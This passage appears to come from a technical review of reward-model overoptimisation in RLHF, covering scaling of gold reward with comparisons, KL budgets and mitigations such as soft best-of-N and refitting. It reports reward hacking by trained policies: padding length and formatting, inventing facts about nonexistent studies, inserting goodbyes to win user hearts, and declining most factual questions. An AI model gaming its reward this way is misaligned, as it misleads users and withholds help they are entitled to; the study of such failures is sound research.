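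The theory explains why gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. The proxy in the construction is a posterior mean, the expected reward of each response given all the comparisons. For any policy chosen from the data, the expected proxy reward therefore equals the expected true reward. A larger KL budget can only raise the highest achievable expected proxy reward, so it cannot lower the expected true reward of the policy that achieves it. In the opening example, the posterior mean is half the noisy score, and the best of 100 responses averages 1.8 in both posterior mean and true reward. A reward model fitted by maximum likelihood lacks this equality, which is why pessimism and ensembles can help it.

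### Testing the comparison limit

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth in the experiment described earlier, with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, always in 300 separate pairs for each prompt. For 128 new prompts they drew 8,192 responses each, and applied best-of-N or reweighted the responses by the exponential of the proxy reward, as the best KL-penalised policy would. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of optimisation. They then fitted several curves in M to these peaks. These are some of the shares of variation explained (R²):

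| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

√(log M) and log M both fit far better than M and √M, but the evidence for choosing between them is much weaker. They fit about equally well for the smallest proxy, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. With exact labels, √(log M) fits better for the larger proxies by a statistically significant margin. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, when matched at both ends of this range of M, they differ by at most 4% of the total rise. Extrapolating to 30 million comparisons gives a further rise equal to 59% of the rise measured so far under √(log M), and 74% under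 log M.

The predicted curve fits less closely when the labels are noisy, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963. Aouad and colleagues drew the noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, and suggest that the curve needs more comparisons to emerge with such labels.

The experiment also differs from the theory because its measured improvement must come from patterns that responses share, which the theory represents only through p. If rewards were independent, comparing 300 separate pairs would identify only the winner of each pair, whose expected advantage is 0.56s however many pairs there are. The comparisons would also give no information about the new responses used to test the proxies.

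Aouad and colleagues chose the best N for each proxy using the gold reward, which a developer does not have. The peaks therefore show what a proxy could achieve if optimisation stopped at the best N.

### Plateaus and evidence from real users

True quality can level off instead of declining. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a light KL penalty (β = 0.005). The gold reward, an average of two larger reward models, levelled off while the proxy reward kept rising. By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not reflected in the gold reward, depending on the policy and the proxy. The gold reward fell from its peak by at most 0.10 standard deviations in these runs. It fell by 0.067 in a run with β = 0.001 and by at most 0.007 in runs with β = 0.01 and 0.05, but each of these settings was run only once.

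In one run, the unsupported share of the proxy gain grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Independent normal noise would have kept the share constant, so the policy was probably learning to exploit particular errors. Length accounted for an estimated 14% to 30% of the unsupported gain, and formatting for up to 35%.

Two proxies had the same accuracy on held-out pairs, 79.8%, but led to opposite failures, neither of which could be predicted from that accuracy. One rewarded confident details, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The other rewarded advice on how to look things up, and policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training.

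People were not the judges in any of these experiments, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. The closest evidence comes from Meta's chatbot. Its users can put a heart on a message, which they do for about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on users, with at least a million prompts each:

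| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation. The most heavily optimised version sometimes included a goodbye in every turn, and both optimised versions produced about half as many follow-up questions.

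Real users gave more hearts at each step, so the proxy still predicted the reaction it was trained on, but hearts are an imperfect measure of a useful answer. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, and some of the decline in that score may reflect the smaller share of the optimisation devoted to helpfulness. The test therefore supports the concern about features that a policy can exaggerate to raise its reward, but it does not show human-judged quality rising and then falling.

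### Setting a KL budget and collecting fresh comparisons

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow like log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the budget by only about 2.3. The rule is hard to use as an absolute limit because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons, a budget of log(pM) corresponds to best-of-N with about 800,000 responses if p = 1, but only about 800 if p = 0.001.

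Developers therefore have to measure where true reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues call the point beyond which it falls the hacking threshold, and their method, HedgeTune, estimates it from sample responses that have both proxy and true rewards. In practice, people have to judge responses produced at several strengths of optimisation. Since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping, the model's distance from its starting point when training ends may matter more than whether a penalty or a stopping rule limits it.

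Softer selection is a partial substitute. Soft best-of-N draws one of the N responses with probability proportional to the exponential of a multiple of its score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, where selection increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic scores as N grew. With N = 75, the benefit was modest, and no setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-N with a pessimistic score kept improving as N grew, while the performance of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell.

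Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the cause more directly, because annotators then see the long or heavily formatted responses that the policy has started to produce. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

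k · (d/k) · (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + b·d·log k.

The last term is the gain from refitting. It is larger for policies that move further, but each round adds less than the one before. The second round adds 0.69bd, the third 0.41bd and the fourth 0.29bd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations with a gold reward model, where over-optimisation diminished from round to round and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.
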